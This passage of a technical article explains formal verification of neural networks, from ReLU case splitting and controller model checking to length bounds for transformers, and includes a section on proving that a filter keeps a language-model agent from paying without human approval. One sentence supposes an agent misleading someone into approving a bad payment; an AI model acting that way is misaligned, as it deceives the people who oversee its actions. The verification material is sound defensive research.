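A verifier can check a learned controller on infinitely many inputs by dividing them into finitely many regions. On each region, the network is a linear function that the verifier can analyse exactly. To check several steps, the verifier combines copies of the network and a model of its surroundings into one larger problem. The computation required can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Covering every future step requires a further proof, and no algorithm can determine for all controllers whether a property holds at every future step.

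A controller repeatedly reads measurements and chooses an action, such as a turn or a change of speed. Jia and Rinard made the set of possible inputs to an aircraft controller finite by rounding each input, but the methods below work with real numbers directly.

### Splitting a network into linear pieces

Many of these networks consist of weighted sums and the function max(z, 0), known as a rectified linear unit or ReLU. When z is positive, the unit is active and outputs z. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0. Once we fix which units are active, only weighted sums remain, so the network's output is a linear function of its input.

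Sena, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking*, give an example with two units:

f(x₁, x₂) = max(2x₁ − 3x₂, 0) + max(x₁ + 4x₂, 0)

Suppose x₁ and x₂ can be any real numbers from −1 to 1, and we want to prove that f never exceeds 5.5. There are four cases:

| First unit | Second unit | Output | Largest output in this region |
|---|---|---|---|
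| Active | Active | 3x₁ + x₂ | 3⅔, at (1, ⅔) |
| Active | Inactive | 2x₁ − 3x₂ | 5, at (1, −1) |
| Inactive | Active | x₁ + 4x₂ | 5, at (1, 1) |
| Inactive | Inactive | 0 | 0 |

Linear programming can find each maximum in polynomial time. The largest output is 5, so the property holds for every pair of real numbers in the square. If the limit were 4.5, the verifier would return a counterexample such as (1, −1).

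A verifier can often skip some of the splitting by using a method called branch and bound. Without any splitting, we know that each unit returns at most 5, so f is at most 10, which is too weak a bound. We then split only on the second unit. If it is inactive, f equals the first unit's value, which is at most 5, so we don't need to split on the first unit. If it is active, splitting on the first unit gives x₁ + 4x₂ ≤ 5 or 3x₁ + x₂ ≤ 4. Three cases and some simple bounds are enough.

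### How hard the problem is

Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a property of this kind is NP-complete. A list of which units are active can serve as the certificate for a violation, because linear programming can then find an input that causes it.

Bollig shows why the problem is hard by turning any 3-SAT formula into a network. Each variable in the formula becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For the clause "A or B or C", the network computes

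1 − max(1 − a − b − c, 0),

which is 0 if all three inputs are 0, and 1 if at least one of them is 1. The network adds up these values to count the true clauses.

The inputs can also be fractions, however, and three inputs of 0.4 would make the clause count as true. For each input r, the network therefore also computes

max(r − 0.5, 0) + max(0.5 − r, 0) − 0.5,

which is zero only if r is 0 or 1. The formula has a solution exactly when some input makes all these extra outputs zero and the count equal to the number of clauses.

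Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) prove in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that the problem remains NP-complete even for narrow networks with at most four units per layer.

The founding case was ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system that Jia and Rinard later checked by enumeration. Katz and colleagues tested their verifier, Reluplex, on 45 of its networks. Each network has 300 ReLU units, which gives 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) conceivable patterns of active and inactive units. According to Sena and colleagues, Reluplex postpones splitting units into active and inactive cases and visits only the cases that matter for the property.

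Verifiers have become much more powerful since then. Developers compare them in an annual competition, which *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best verifiers can handle networks with more than a million neurons for some properties, such as robustness to small input changes. Networks with more than a few million neurons are still hard to verify.

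These sizes don't carry over directly to other properties. A robustness check covers a small region around one input, where most units may stay either active or inactive throughout, so the verifier doesn't have to split on them. Over a larger region, more units can switch, so even a much smaller network may be harder to check.

Tools for verifying ordinary software do far worse on neural networks. Manino and colleagues ran eight of them on 912 pieces of network code, ranging from single functions to full networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, a tool gave the correct verdict in 11% of cases and a wrong one in 3%. Roughly one in five of the verdicts they gave was wrong, so these tools are not sound verifiers for such code. Their advantage is that they analyse the code as it runs, including its rounding, while most specialised verifiers assume exact real numbers.

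A yes-or-no verdict also doesn't show how common failures are. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, describe a small network that should never output a negative number when its two inputs are between 0 and 1. The input (1, 0) gives −5, so the property fails. To count the failures, they keep cutting the input region in half until every piece is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. With inputs rounded to two decimal places, 8,951 of the 10,201 possible inputs fail. An ordinary verifier would return the same verdict if only one input failed.

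Counting all of a network's failures is harder than finding one. Marzari and colleagues prove that the counting problem is #P-complete, which makes it as hard as counting the solutions of a 3-SAT formula. For larger networks, they therefore estimate a lower bound on the failure rate that holds with a stated probability.

### Sigmoid, tanh and softmax

Some networks use smooth functions instead of ReLUs. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), rises from 0 to 1, and tanh is a rescaled version that rises from −1 to 1. Softmax also uses exponentials. None of these functions consists of finitely many linear pieces, so splitting into cases no longer gives an exact answer.

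If the exponential appears only in the last layer, we can usually avoid it. A sigmoid output exceeds 0.9 exactly when its input z exceeds ln 9, or about 2.197, so the verifier can check z instead. Softmax keeps scores in the same order, so the verifier can find the most probable token by comparing the scores directly. These shortcuts don't work for the softmax inside each attention layer of a transformer, because later layers depend on the exact weights.

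Exact questions about sigmoid networks can be expressed in the arithmetic of real numbers with addition, multiplication and the exponential function. Alfred Tarski proved that this arithmetic is decidable without the exponential function, and asked whether it remains decidable with it. Macintyre and Wilkie proved that it does if Schanuel's conjecture is true, as *On the Existential Theory of the Reals Enriched with Integer Powers* (2025) recounts. Kojelis and Lutz (2026) note in *Constant-Depth Rational-Weight GNNs and their Connection to Schanuel's Conjecture* that verifying feed-forward sigmoid networks is also decidable if the conjecture is true.

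The main difficulty is recognising when two numbers are exactly equal. Suppose a network violates a property only if some expression with exponentials equals zero. If the value isn't zero, computing enough digits will eventually show this, but if it is zero, computing more digits never rules out a later nonzero one. Schanuel's conjecture would help because it rules out a wide range of unexpected algebraic relations between numbers and their exponentials. For example, it implies that no nontrivial polynomial equation with integer coefficients connects e and π.

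*On the elementary theory of the real exponential field* (Berarducci and Gallinaro, 2026) gives another proof of the conditional result. It shows that, if the conjecture is true, a specific list of axioms settles every statement in this arithmetic. A computer could then decide any statement by searching through all possible proofs until it finds one that proves or disproves the statement.

Schanuel's conjecture does not appear to be among the many famous conjectures that AI systems have proved in 2026. Kojelis and Lutz called it unsolved in October, and in November D'Aquino and Eterović (2026) still had to assume it for the main theorem of *Revisiting the conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel*. Whether exact verification of sigmoid networks is decidable therefore still depends on the conjecture. If the conjecture is false, the problem might still be decidable for some other reason.

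Most practical checks don't need an exact answer and can allow a small tolerance δ. The verifier must report a possible violation if some output comes within δ of the forbidden region, and must report safety if every output stays more than 2δ away. Between these two cases, either answer is acceptable. A report of safety still means that no output is in the forbidden region. Bournez and colleagues prove that this version is NP-complete for networks of width six with sigmoid, tanh and many other smooth functions. The exact problem for ReLU networks is also NP-complete.

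A verifier can also enclose the curve between straight lines. For z between 0 and 1, the sigmoid function lies between 0.5 + 0.231z and 0.5 + 0.25z. These lines are never more than 0.02 apart, and splitting the interval brings them closer together. Sena and colleagues use a third method, which replaces the function with a lookup table.

### Unrolling a controller for k steps

The checks described so far each cover a single decision. But a controller's action changes the next measurement it receives, so a series of individually reasonable actions can still end in an accident.

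Take a car whose controller steers it back towards the centre of its lane. Let y be the car's distance from the centre in metres, with negative numbers to the left. The network has two ReLU units and moves the car by

−2.2 max(y, 0) + 2.2 max(−y, 0),

which equals −2.2y. The car's next position is therefore y − 2.2y = −1.2y, so it always overshoots and ends up slightly further from the centre on the other side. It starts within 0.5 metres of the centre and must never be more than 1 metre away.

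Bounded model checking encodes k steps of this process as one set of constraints, with a variable for each position, y₀ to yₖ, and a copy of the network between each position and the next. A solver then searches for a starting position that leads to a violation.

With k = 3, there is none, because the car gets no further than 0.864 metres from the centre. With k = 4, the solver finds a violation:

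0.5, −0.6, 0.72, −0.864, 1.0368

An engineer can replay this run to see exactly what went wrong.

The surroundings may also be unpredictable. If wind can push the car by up to 0.1 metres at each step, we add a variable for each push and let the solver choose its value. The car can then leave its lane after three steps, at a distance of up to 1.228 metres. The earlier proof for k = 3 is still correct, but only for a road without wind.

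Each copy of a network with m units allows up to 2ᵐ patterns of active units, so k copies allow up to 2ᵐᵏ. For the car, four steps allow 256 patterns. A good solver can avoid checking most of them, because the car changes sides at every step, so its starting side determines the whole pattern. For a controller with 300 units, ten steps allow up to 2³⁰⁰⁰ patterns, and there may be no such shortcut.

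Bournez and colleagues show how the number of steps affects the difficulty of checking a ReLU network of width four that repeatedly updates four numbers between 0 and 1. They ask whether some starting point in a given region leads to a target region. This problem is NP-complete if the maximum number of steps is written in unary, NEXPTIME-complete if it is written in binary, and undecidable if there is no maximum.

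The undecidability proof stores a Turing machine's memory in the base-4 digits of a few numbers, writing each 0 on the tape as the digit 1 and each 1 as the digit 3. A tape that begins with 0 then gives a number between ⅓ and ½, and one that begins with 1 gives a number between 5/6 and 1. The gap between these ranges allows a ReLU network, whose output varies continuously with its input, to read the first symbol.

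Most points in the starting region do not represent any tape, and one of them might reach the target by accident. The network therefore uses its fourth number as a flag, which starts at 0 and rises permanently if the simulation reads an invalid digit. Bournez and colleagues require the flag to be 0 in the target region, so only a genuine computation can reach that region.

This proof requires numbers with unlimited precision. A fixed-precision controller and surroundings with finitely many states together form a finite system, so the question is decidable for any number of steps. In practice, there are usually far too many states to check one by one.

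### From k steps to every step

Suppose we retrain the car's controller so that it moves the car by −1.8y instead of −2.2y. Without wind, the next position is −0.8y, so the car gets closer to the centre with each step. Bounded model checking will find no violation for k = 10 or k = 1,000, but no value of k covers every future step.

Ordinary induction proves that the car never leaves the lane. The car starts within 1 metre of the centre, and if it is within 1 metre at one step, it is within 0.8 metres at the next. The proof still holds if wind moves the car by up to 0.1 metres at each step, because 0.8 + 0.1 is less than 1.

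Induction can fail even when the property is true. Suppose the steering has a delay, so that at each step the car moves from its current distance y to z, the position the controller chose one step earlier. During the same step, the controller chooses y/2 as the position after z. The state is now the pair (y, z), and both start between −0.5 and 0.5.

The rule that y stays between −1 and 1 is true, but ordinary induction can't prove it. The state (0, 100) satisfies the rule, but the next state breaks it because y is 100. The car can never reach (0, 100), but the induction step has to consider every state that satisfies the rule.

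A method called k-induction solves this problem by assuming more. It has two parts:

1. Show that the rule holds in the first k states of every run.
2. Show that if the rule holds in any k consecutive states, it also holds in the next one.

With k = 2, the first part holds because y and z both start between −0.5 and 0.5. The second part holds because, in any three consecutive states, the delay makes the third position half of the first, so if the first is within 1 metre of the centre, the third is within 0.5 metres. The rule therefore holds forever. A solver can check both parts, since each involves only a few copies of the network.

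Ordinary induction also works if we strengthen the rule to require both y and z to stay between −1 and 1. Finding a suitable stronger rule can be difficult for a large network, while increasing k is automatic.

However, k-induction can fail for every k, even when the system is safe. Imagine two safe states that the system can alternate between any number of times before moving to an unsafe one. The system can still be safe if no run from a starting state reaches these two states. But the second part of the proof fails for every k, because k alternating safe states can precede the unsafe one. For systems with finitely many states, requiring the k states to be different solves this problem.

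The other way to cover every step is to use a completeness threshold, a number K such that if no violation occurs within K steps, none ever will. Suppose a robot moves one cell at a time on a 4 × 4 grid. If it can reach a forbidden cell, it can do so within 15 steps, because any path that visits a cell twice contains a loop that we can cut out. Checking 15 steps therefore covers runs of every length.

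The real threshold is often much lower. If the robot starts in a corner and can move to any neighbouring cell, the furthest cell is six moves away, so checking six steps is enough. But we can use this lower number only if we know which moves are possible.

For real-valued states, there may be no useful limit on the number of steps to check. If the overshooting car starts within a millionth of a metre of the centre, it first leaves its lane after 76 steps, and with a smaller starting range it leaves even later. Any system that can fail has a first step at which it can do so, but no algorithm can calculate a completeness threshold K for every ReLU network. Such an algorithm would let us decide whether a network-controlled system ever fails by checking K steps, and Bournez and colleagues proved that this question is undecidable.

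### Checking controllers in practice

Many tools avoid splitting into so many cases by calculating, for each step, a region that contains every state the system could be in. If none of these regions includes an unsafe state, the system is safe. Exact regions become too complicated for large networks, so the tools use simpler shapes that are slightly larger than the exact regions.

These shapes can grow quickly when a tool doesn't record how numbers are related. In the retrained car, y starts between −0.5 and 0.5, so the correction lies between −0.9 and 0.9. A tool that treats the two as independent computes a range of ±1.4 metres for the position after one step and ±3.92 metres after two. The actual ranges are ±0.4 and ±0.32 metres. The tool is sound, but its ranges are too wide to prove that this car is safe. A tool that records the relation between position and correction can prove it.

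A good result for single decisions is weak evidence about whole runs. VNN-COMP focuses on networks in isolation, so there is a separate competition for networks that control a changing system, which Sasaki and colleagues (2026) report on. Four tools took part in 2026. Sasaki and colleagues warn that the choice of test problems involved compromises and may favour some tools over others.

Researchers had studied the ACAS Xu networks for years, mostly by checking properties of individual advisories. In 2022, *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* instead analysed whole encounters between two aircraft. It assumed perfect sensors, immediate obedience to the advice and an intruder that flies in a straight line. Even under these favourable conditions, it found encounters in which the original networks let the aircraft collide.

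This result concerns an early prototype, so it doesn't show that any aircraft in service is unsafe. The study could check whole encounters because simple equations describe how aircraft move.

### What carries over to language-model agents

Some parts of an agent system are even easier to model than a car. An agent may have a short list of permitted actions, and a finite automaton can express a rule about their order, such as the rule discussed earlier that every payment needs a new approval.

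Suppose a filter enforces this rule with a flag. The flag turns on when a person approves a payment and off when a payment goes through, and the filter blocks any payment while the flag is off. To check the filter, we can assume the language model might attempt any action at any time.

The filter and the rule together have only two reachable states. Either no approval has been given and the flag is off, or approval has been given and the flag is on. In each state, the next event can be an approval, an attempted payment or something else. None of these six transitions breaks the rule, so the filter enforces it for runs of any length, whichever language model the agent uses.

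The same method also finds faults. Suppose the flag turns off only when the bank confirms the payment, one step later. Then the sequence approve, pay, pay breaks the rule. A three-step check finds the second payment, which a two-step check misses.

Other properties depend on what the agent's surroundings do. There is no agreed finite model of websites, people and software tools, so the checker has to choose one. The safest choice is to allow every possible response, as we did for the language model. But this makes many useful claims impossible to prove, such as the claim that an agent's emails never cause anyone to send money to a fraudster. If the model allows the recipients to do anything, it includes cases where they send the money whatever the emails say.

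The alternative is to limit the responses, for example by assuming that a colleague answers each request with "yes", "no" or silence. This makes the number of cases manageable, but the proof then doesn't cover a colleague who says yes and volunteers a password. For the car, we can measure the wind and choose a limit with some margin, but nobody knows how to set a similar limit on what people may write.

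If the claim depends on how the language model behaves, the check must also cover the model's response to every text it might receive. Even a short web page has far too many possible versions to check, and the agent may read a new page at every step. Assuming that the model could produce any output avoids this problem, but the proof then covers only what the filter blocks, so an agent that misleads someone into approving a bad payment would still pass.

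## When does a check up to one length settle all longer inputs?

A check up to some length settles all longer inputs only if we know enough about the model to rule out faults that appear only on longer inputs. Knowing the model's type and size can be enough. If two finite automata differ, they differ on some string shorter than their combined number of states. For fixed-precision transformers without position embeddings, the required length can grow exponentially with the model's size. If attention is more precise, no algorithm can calculate a sufficient length.

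### A fault that starts at length k + 1

In the toy model from the first section, b's score is the number of b's in the input and a's score is 3.5. If we change a's score to k + 0.5, a beats b on every input of up to k symbols and loses on a string of k + 1 b's. So for every k, some model passes an exhaustive check up to length k and fails on one string of length k + 1. If we know only a model's answers up to length k, we can't conclude anything about its answers on longer inputs, however large k is.

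But the model must store a larger number for the fault to first appear on a longer input. If it stores a's score in ten bits, one of them after the binary point, the score is at most 511.5. A string of 512 b's then beats it, so every such model fails on some input of at most 512 symbols. Each extra bit doubles this length.

### Finite automata

Two finite automata with m and n states that accept different sets of strings must differ on a string of at most m + n − 2 symbols. To see why, put all m + n states in one list and sort them into groups:

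1. Start with two groups, the accepting states and the rejecting states. (If one group is empty, the automata both accept everything or both reject everything.)
2. Split a group if the same symbol leads from two of its states to different groups.
3. Repeat until nothing changes.

After j rounds of splitting, two states are in the same group exactly when no string of at most j symbols leads to acceptance from one and rejection from the other. Each round adds at least one group until the process ends. We start with two groups and can have at most m + n, so there are at most m + n − 2 rounds. If the two starting states are still in the same group at the end, no string of any length is accepted by one automaton and rejected by the other.

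Some pairs reach this limit. For example, suppose a three-state automaton rejects only strings whose length leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3, and a five-state automaton rejects only those whose length leaves remainder 1 or 4 when divided by 5. Both reject lengths 1 and 4 and accept lengths 0, 2, 3 and 5. They first differ at length 6, which is 3 + 5 − 2.

The rule also applies to fixed-precision recurrent networks, since they are finite automata. The small network discussed earlier had 16 possible states, and an automaton that rejects every string needs only one state. So if the network accepts any string, it accepts one of at most 16 + 1 − 2 = 15 symbols.

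### Length complexity

*Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (Chen, Ma and Li, 2025) defines this kind of limit for any class of rules that accept or reject strings, such as automata, grammars or programs. Each rule has a complexity, which might be its number of states or the length of its description. The length complexity N(c) is the smallest length such that any two different rules of complexity at most c give different answers on some string of at most N(c) symbols.

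A learner sees the right answer for every string up to some length and has to find the rule. If that length is below N(c), two different rules can fit all the data, so no learner can always succeed. At N(c), picking the simplest rule that fits is enough. A verifier must therefore compare a model with a correct reference on every string up to length N(c).

N(c) always exists. There are only finitely many rules of complexity at most c, so there are finitely many pairs to compare, and each pair of different rules has a shortest string on which they disagree. N(c) is the longest of these. But we may be unable to calculate it, or even to calculate a larger number that would do instead. Chen and colleagues prove that a computable upper bound exists exactly when an algorithm can decide whether two rules are equivalent. The proof has two directions:

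- **From a bound to a decision.** Given two rules, calculate the bound for the more complex one and run both rules on every string up to that length. If they never disagree, they are equivalent.
- **From a decision to a bound.** List all rules of complexity at most c and use the algorithm to find the pairs that aren't equivalent. For each of these pairs, try longer and longer strings until the two rules disagree. The search always ends, and the longest string found gives N(c).

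No algorithm can decide whether two context-free grammars, which describe the syntax of most programming languages, generate the same strings. Any proposed formula for a sufficient length to check therefore gives a length that is too short for some pair of grammars. Completeness thresholds for neural controllers are impossible to calculate in general for much the same reason.

### Programs that count

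C-RASP, the language of counting programs discussed earlier, has the same problem. Its programs can count the positions so far that meet some condition, add and subtract such counts, and compare the result with a constant. For example, a program can recognise balanced brackets nested at most four deep by checking that

- at every position, the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing brackets is between 0 and 4, and
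- at the end, the difference is 0.

This program has depth two because its counts are nested. To check a condition at every position, it counts the positions where the condition fails and requires that count to be zero.

*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that it is undecidable whether a C-RASP program accepts at least one string, even for programs of depth two. Like the proof for softmax transformers described earlier, this one uses Hilbert's tenth problem, which is to decide whether a polynomial equation has whole-number solutions.

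The difficult part is multiplication. To express x · y = z, the program accepts only strings with a certain pattern. For 2 · 3 = 6, the string is

xx zzyZZY zzyZZY zzyZZY

without the spaces. It has two x's, three y's and six z's. The capital letters help with the checking. At each y, the number of z's minus the number of Z's must equal the number of x's, which forces every block of z's to have the same length as the block of x's. At each Y, the numbers of z's and Z's must be equal. A few more comparisons fix the order of the letters.

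A longer program can check several equations in a row, separated by a special symbol, and require each variable to have the same value throughout. It accepts some string if and only if the equations have a solution. An algorithm that could decide whether two programs are equivalent could therefore solve Hilbert's tenth problem by comparing this program with one that rejects everything. No algorithm can solve that problem, so equivalence is undecidable and the length complexity of C-RASP has no computable bound.

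Even for a short equation, the shortest string that a C-RASP program accepts can be very long. The smallest solution of x² − 61y² = 1 with positive y is x = 1,766,319,049 and y = 226,153,980. A program for this equation has to represent x² by x² copies of one letter, so it rejects every string of up to 3 × 10¹⁸ symbols but accepts a longer one.

C-RASP programs recognise the same sets of strings as transformers that round numbers to a fixed number of bits everywhere except inside attention. So the result also applies to those transformers, even when they have only two layers.

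Chen and colleagues' earlier bounds cover simpler programs. For programs that make a single comparison of counts, the required length grows at most with the square of the largest constant. They also give a bound for some programs of depth two. Yang and colleagues show that this restricted type can't express the bracket program because the type lacks constants like the 4, so the two results are compatible.

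### Counting without subtraction

The multiplication proof depends on subtraction. The difference between two counts can rise and fall any number of times, so a condition on it can keep switching between true and false. If a program can only add, a condition such as "the number of a's plus twice the number of b's is at least 5" stays true once it becomes true. Yang and colleagues call the part of C-RASP without subtraction its positive fragment. They prove that it recognises the same sets of strings as transformers that also round to fixed precision inside attention.

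For this fragment, it is enough to check inputs up to a length at most exponential in the size of the programs. To prove this, Yang and colleagues first combine two programs into one that accepts exactly the strings on which they differ. They then translate it into a logic whose only operator for order is "at some earlier position". In this logic, "at least three a's" becomes "an a, with an a before it, with another a before that". A threshold of p bits can require 2ᵖ such steps, so the translation can be exponentially longer than the program. But if any string satisfies a formula in this logic, then so does some string of length polynomial in the formula's size.

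The bound can't be much better in general. Over an alphabet that contains only a, the program "there are exactly n a's" accepts only the string of length n. On every shorter string, it agrees with a program that rejects everything, so a check must reach length n to tell them apart. If we write n in binary, 30 digits are enough for an n of almost 1.1 billion.

However, most strings up to such a length don't need to be checked. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that if two programs in the positive fragment differ, they differ on a string with a short description. The description's length is at most polynomial in the size of the programs, and it can include instructions such as "repeat ab 1,000,000 times", with the number written in binary. There are only exponentially many such descriptions, whereas the number of strings of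 exponential length is doubly exponential.

The proof turns the program into an automaton with counters and takes an accepting run. It cuts out all loops, then puts back only a few different ones, repeating each as often as needed for the counters to reach the required values. This is why highly repetitive strings are enough. Deciding whether a program in the positive fragment accepts at least one string is NP-complete.

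The result also helps explain why training on short strings works for some tasks and fails for others. In the counting task, a program checks for more than k a's. It only has to store k, so its size grows with log k. In the parity task, a program checks for an even number of a's, and at most 2k. The known program for this lists all k + 1 permitted numbers. The bound of Zetzsche and colleagues implies that a number of training strings polynomial in k is enough for the counting task, while the parity task may need exponentially many. In their experiments, transformers trained on the counting task were almost perfect on longer strings, but those trained on the parity task failed even for moderate k. The bound for parity is only an upper bound, so it doesn't prove that the task needs that much data.

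The reduction from doubly to singly exponential doesn't automatically apply to transformers. Yang and colleagues translate a fixed-precision transformer into a program in the positive fragment, but the program can be exponentially larger than the transformer. They leave open whether a polynomial translation exists.

### Two transformers that agree up to length C

Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, calculate a sufficient length C directly from the transformers' dimensions, without this translation. They prove that if two fixed-precision transformers give the same output at every position of every string of at most C symbols, they also do so for all longer strings. The transformers use softmax attention over earlier positions only.

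The proof depends on how attention adds numbers. At fixed precision, adding enough copies of any positive number causes an overflow. An attention head can therefore count earlier positions of the same kind only up to some limit r, and it can't distinguish r from any larger number. These capped counts never decrease as the model reads more text.

We can therefore describe the two models together as a finite automaton that never returns to a state after leaving it. One final state means that the models have disagreed.

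Take a shortest string that reaches this final state. If one of its symbols left the state unchanged, we could delete that symbol and still reach disagreement, so the string wouldn't be the shortest. Every symbol must therefore change the state, and the string can't be longer than the largest possible number of changes. Henry and colleagues bound this number in two ways, and C is the smaller of the results:

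C₀ = r × (L₁D₁F^(h₁+1) + L₂D₂F^(h₂+1)) + 1

C₁ = (rL + V)! / ((rL)! × V!)

The two models have L₁ and L₂ layers, and L is the larger of L₁ and L₂. Their widths, D₁ and D₂, are how many numbers they store for each position, and each of their attention heads has width h₁ or h₂, respectively. The number format can represent F different values, and the vocabulary has V symbols.

C₀ comes from counting everything the heads can track. A head's score for an earlier position depends on a vector of h numbers, which has Fʰ possible values. For each of these vectors, the head needs a capped count for each of the F possible values of each coordinate it reads. This gives DF^(h+1) counts per layer, and each can rise at most r times. The final 1 is for the move into the disagreement state.

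C₁ instead comes from a limit on how deeply the models can nest facts about order, such as "there is an earlier a with a b before it". Each layer adds at most r levels of nesting, so L layers give at most rL. With rL levels and V symbols, the set of such facts that are true can change at most C₁ − 1 times. The switch from agreement to disagreement adds one more change, for a total of at most C₁.

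The table uses a coarse number format with only the whole numbers from −7 to 7 and two infinities, which gives F = 17 and r = 8. The two models in each row have the same dimensions.

| Layers | Width | Attention heads | Vocabulary | C₀ | C₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 36,993 | 4,845 |
| 12 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 221,953 | 3,921,225 |
| 12 | 64 | 4 | 4 | About 10²⁵ | 3,921,225 |
| 12 | 64 | 4 | 50,000 | About 10²⁵ | About 10³⁰¹ |

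In the third row, C₁ is the number of ways to choose 4 things from 100. The number of strings up to that length has more than two million digits, so nobody could check them by running each one. If a model's context limit is shorter than C, the theorem doesn't reduce the number of inputs to check, because every input that fits in the context is shorter than C.

Realistic number formats make the bound much larger. In the common 16-bit format, a sum can include about 1.1 trillion copies of the smallest positive number before it overflows. With that value of r, C₁ is about 10²⁶ for a 12-layer model, even if the vocabulary has only two symbols. Henry and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem describes how the required length grows but doesn't yet give realistic numbers.

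### Differences that appear late

The length a check must cover unavoidably depends partly on numerical precision. Henry and colleagues construct two two-layer transformers that should output 1 at every position that has an earlier symbol. In both, the first layer attends equally to all earlier positions, but its sum overflows when there are more than k of them, which makes its output 0. One model passes this result on, so it is correct up to position k + 1 and wrong after that. The other model's second layer attends only to positions where the first layer gave 1. There are never more than k of these, so the second layer doesn't overflow and the model is correct at every position. The two models therefore agree on every string of at most k + 1 symbols. A more precise format allows a larger k with the same number of layers and the same width.

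Depth matters too. One task in Henry and colleagues' experiments is to detect whether a string starts with an a and has at least k alternating blocks of a's and b's. For example, aabba has three blocks. Recognising more blocks takes more layers.

A model that looks for k blocks and one that looks for k + 1 both answer "no" on every string shorter than k symbols, because such a string can't have k blocks. Testing on these strings therefore can't show which of the two models we have. The shortest string that separates them has exactly k symbols, such as aba for k = 3 or abab for k = 4.

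Random tests just above this threshold are also unlikely to separate the models. For k = 20, only one of the 1,048,576 strings of length 20 separates them. At length 40, about 31% of strings do, because many reach 20 blocks. At length 100, nearly every string that starts with an a separates them.

These figures count a disagreement at any position. If a tester looks only at the answer after the last symbol, the models differ only on strings with exactly 20 blocks. At length 100, that is about one string in 12 billion, because almost all the others that start with an a have more than 20 blocks, and both models answer "yes" to them.

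### When most strings are enough

Henry and colleagues also prove a version that allows some disagreement. Choose a small fraction ε and a length K of at least

V × (C + ln(1/ε) + √(ln²(1/ε) + 2C ln(1/ε))).

If two models disagree on at most a fraction ε of all strings of up to K symbols, they disagree on less than 3ε of all strings up to any greater length.

This works because the automaton eventually reaches a state it can never leave. In any other state, at least one of the V symbols moves it forward, so a random symbol does so with probability at least 1/V. After K random symbols, it has almost certainly reached a state it can't leave. If that isn't the disagreement state, the models will agree on everything that follows.

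For C = 3,921,225, four symbols and ε = 1%, K is about 15.7 million. A tester can sample strings of this length instead of trying them all. If the two models agree on 299 random strings, we can be 95% confident that they disagree on fewer than 1% of strings up to length K, and therefore on fewer than 3% up to any greater length. Each model has to process about 4.7 billion symbols, which is feasible for a small model.

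But the strings must be uniformly random, which for a language model means gibberish. The result therefore gives little assurance about the text people type, and it does not rule out a fault that an attacker could find. Henry and colleagues extend the result to some other distributions of symbols, provided the test strings are long enough for the automaton to get stuck.

For a fixed amount of text, a few long strings can be far more informative than many short ones. In theory, raising the length from C to VC can cut the number of strings needed by a factor of at least Vᶜ/2. Henry and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained ordinary 32-bit transformers on the block task and two others, then tested them on strings five times as long. Tasks that require a larger transformer also needed longer training strings. The size of the model being trained mattered much less than the theory allows.

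### Why another definition needs longer strings

The exponential bounds are consistent with the doubly exponential strings described earlier for transformers with unique-hard attention and masks. Those transformers use positions as memory cells, which requires heads that look up the most recent match. The exponential bounds apply to softmax heads, which add up all matching positions. At fixed precision, softmax heads can detect that a match occurred earlier but not, in general, which match was the latest.

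If unique-hard heads see only earlier positions and always choose the leftmost match, the translation into the logic of Bergsträßer and colleagues needs only the operator "at some earlier position". Any satisfiable formula with only this operator has a short satisfying string, so the length of the shortest accepted string is again at most exponential in the transformer's size.

Both kinds of model can use fixed precision, so knowing that a transformer has fixed precision isn't enough to determine what input length to check up to. Bergsträßer and colleagues show that the version that can look up the most recent match has an equivalent finite automaton with at most doubly exponentially many states. The rule m + n − 2 then gives a sufficient length that is also doubly exponential.

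### What the theorems assume

All these results compare a model with a reference, so agreement proves that the model is correct only if the reference is. For a simple prohibition, a correct reference is easy to find. If a small addition to the model outputs 1 when a violation occurs and 0 otherwise, the reference is a model that always outputs 0. For a task such as giving harmless advice, nobody has a correct reference or knows how large a transformer would have to be to serve as one.

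The size limit must cover both the model and the correct rule it is checked against. We can read a trained model's size from its file. But if we only assume that the correct rule fits in a transformer of a certain size, the conclusion about longer inputs depends on that assumption.

The arithmetic also has to follow fixed rules. Henry and colleagues assume that the order of the terms doesn't affect a sum inside attention, which isn't always true on real hardware. They also leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step found in most transformers.

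Position embeddings are a bigger problem. If a model learns a separate vector for each position, the vector for position 5,001 can change the model's behaviour in a way that no check up to length 5,000 would reveal. Yang and colleagues and Henry and colleagues therefore exclude position embeddings from their theorems for fixed-precision transformers.

There are partial exceptions. Yang and colleagues describe bounds by Izzo, Nichani and Lee for transformers with one or two layers. These bounds allow embeddings that repeat after a fixed number of positions and others that affect attention only over a limited distance, but they require the model's internal functions to change smoothly. Henry and colleagues can add heads that see only the last W positions, which gives the model some information about order. This multiplies C₀ by WL + 1, which is 1,201 for a window of W = 100 and L = 12 layers.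 They don't cover rotary embeddings, a widely used method that rotates a token's vectors by an angle based on its position.

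## What is lost when a guarantee is used outside its bounds?

A guarantee gives no assurance outside its bounds, even if an input is only one token too long or the weights have changed only slightly. The property may still hold, but confidence in it has to come from tests or from an argument about how the model works.

### Why there is no partial credit

If a result about every input in D is true of one model, it is also true of a model that gives the same outputs on D but fails on every other input. The result can't be used to distinguish the two models, however large D is.

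For example, the proof for the toy model covers none of the 16 strings of four symbols, although the model fails only on bbbb.

We can sometimes keep part of a guarantee outside its bounds by looking at which facts the proof used. Here, the proof used the length limit only to show that a string has at most three b's, so the same argument covers strings of any length with at most three b's. If we checked the 14 short strings only by running them, we have no argument to reuse.

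### Longer inputs and conversations

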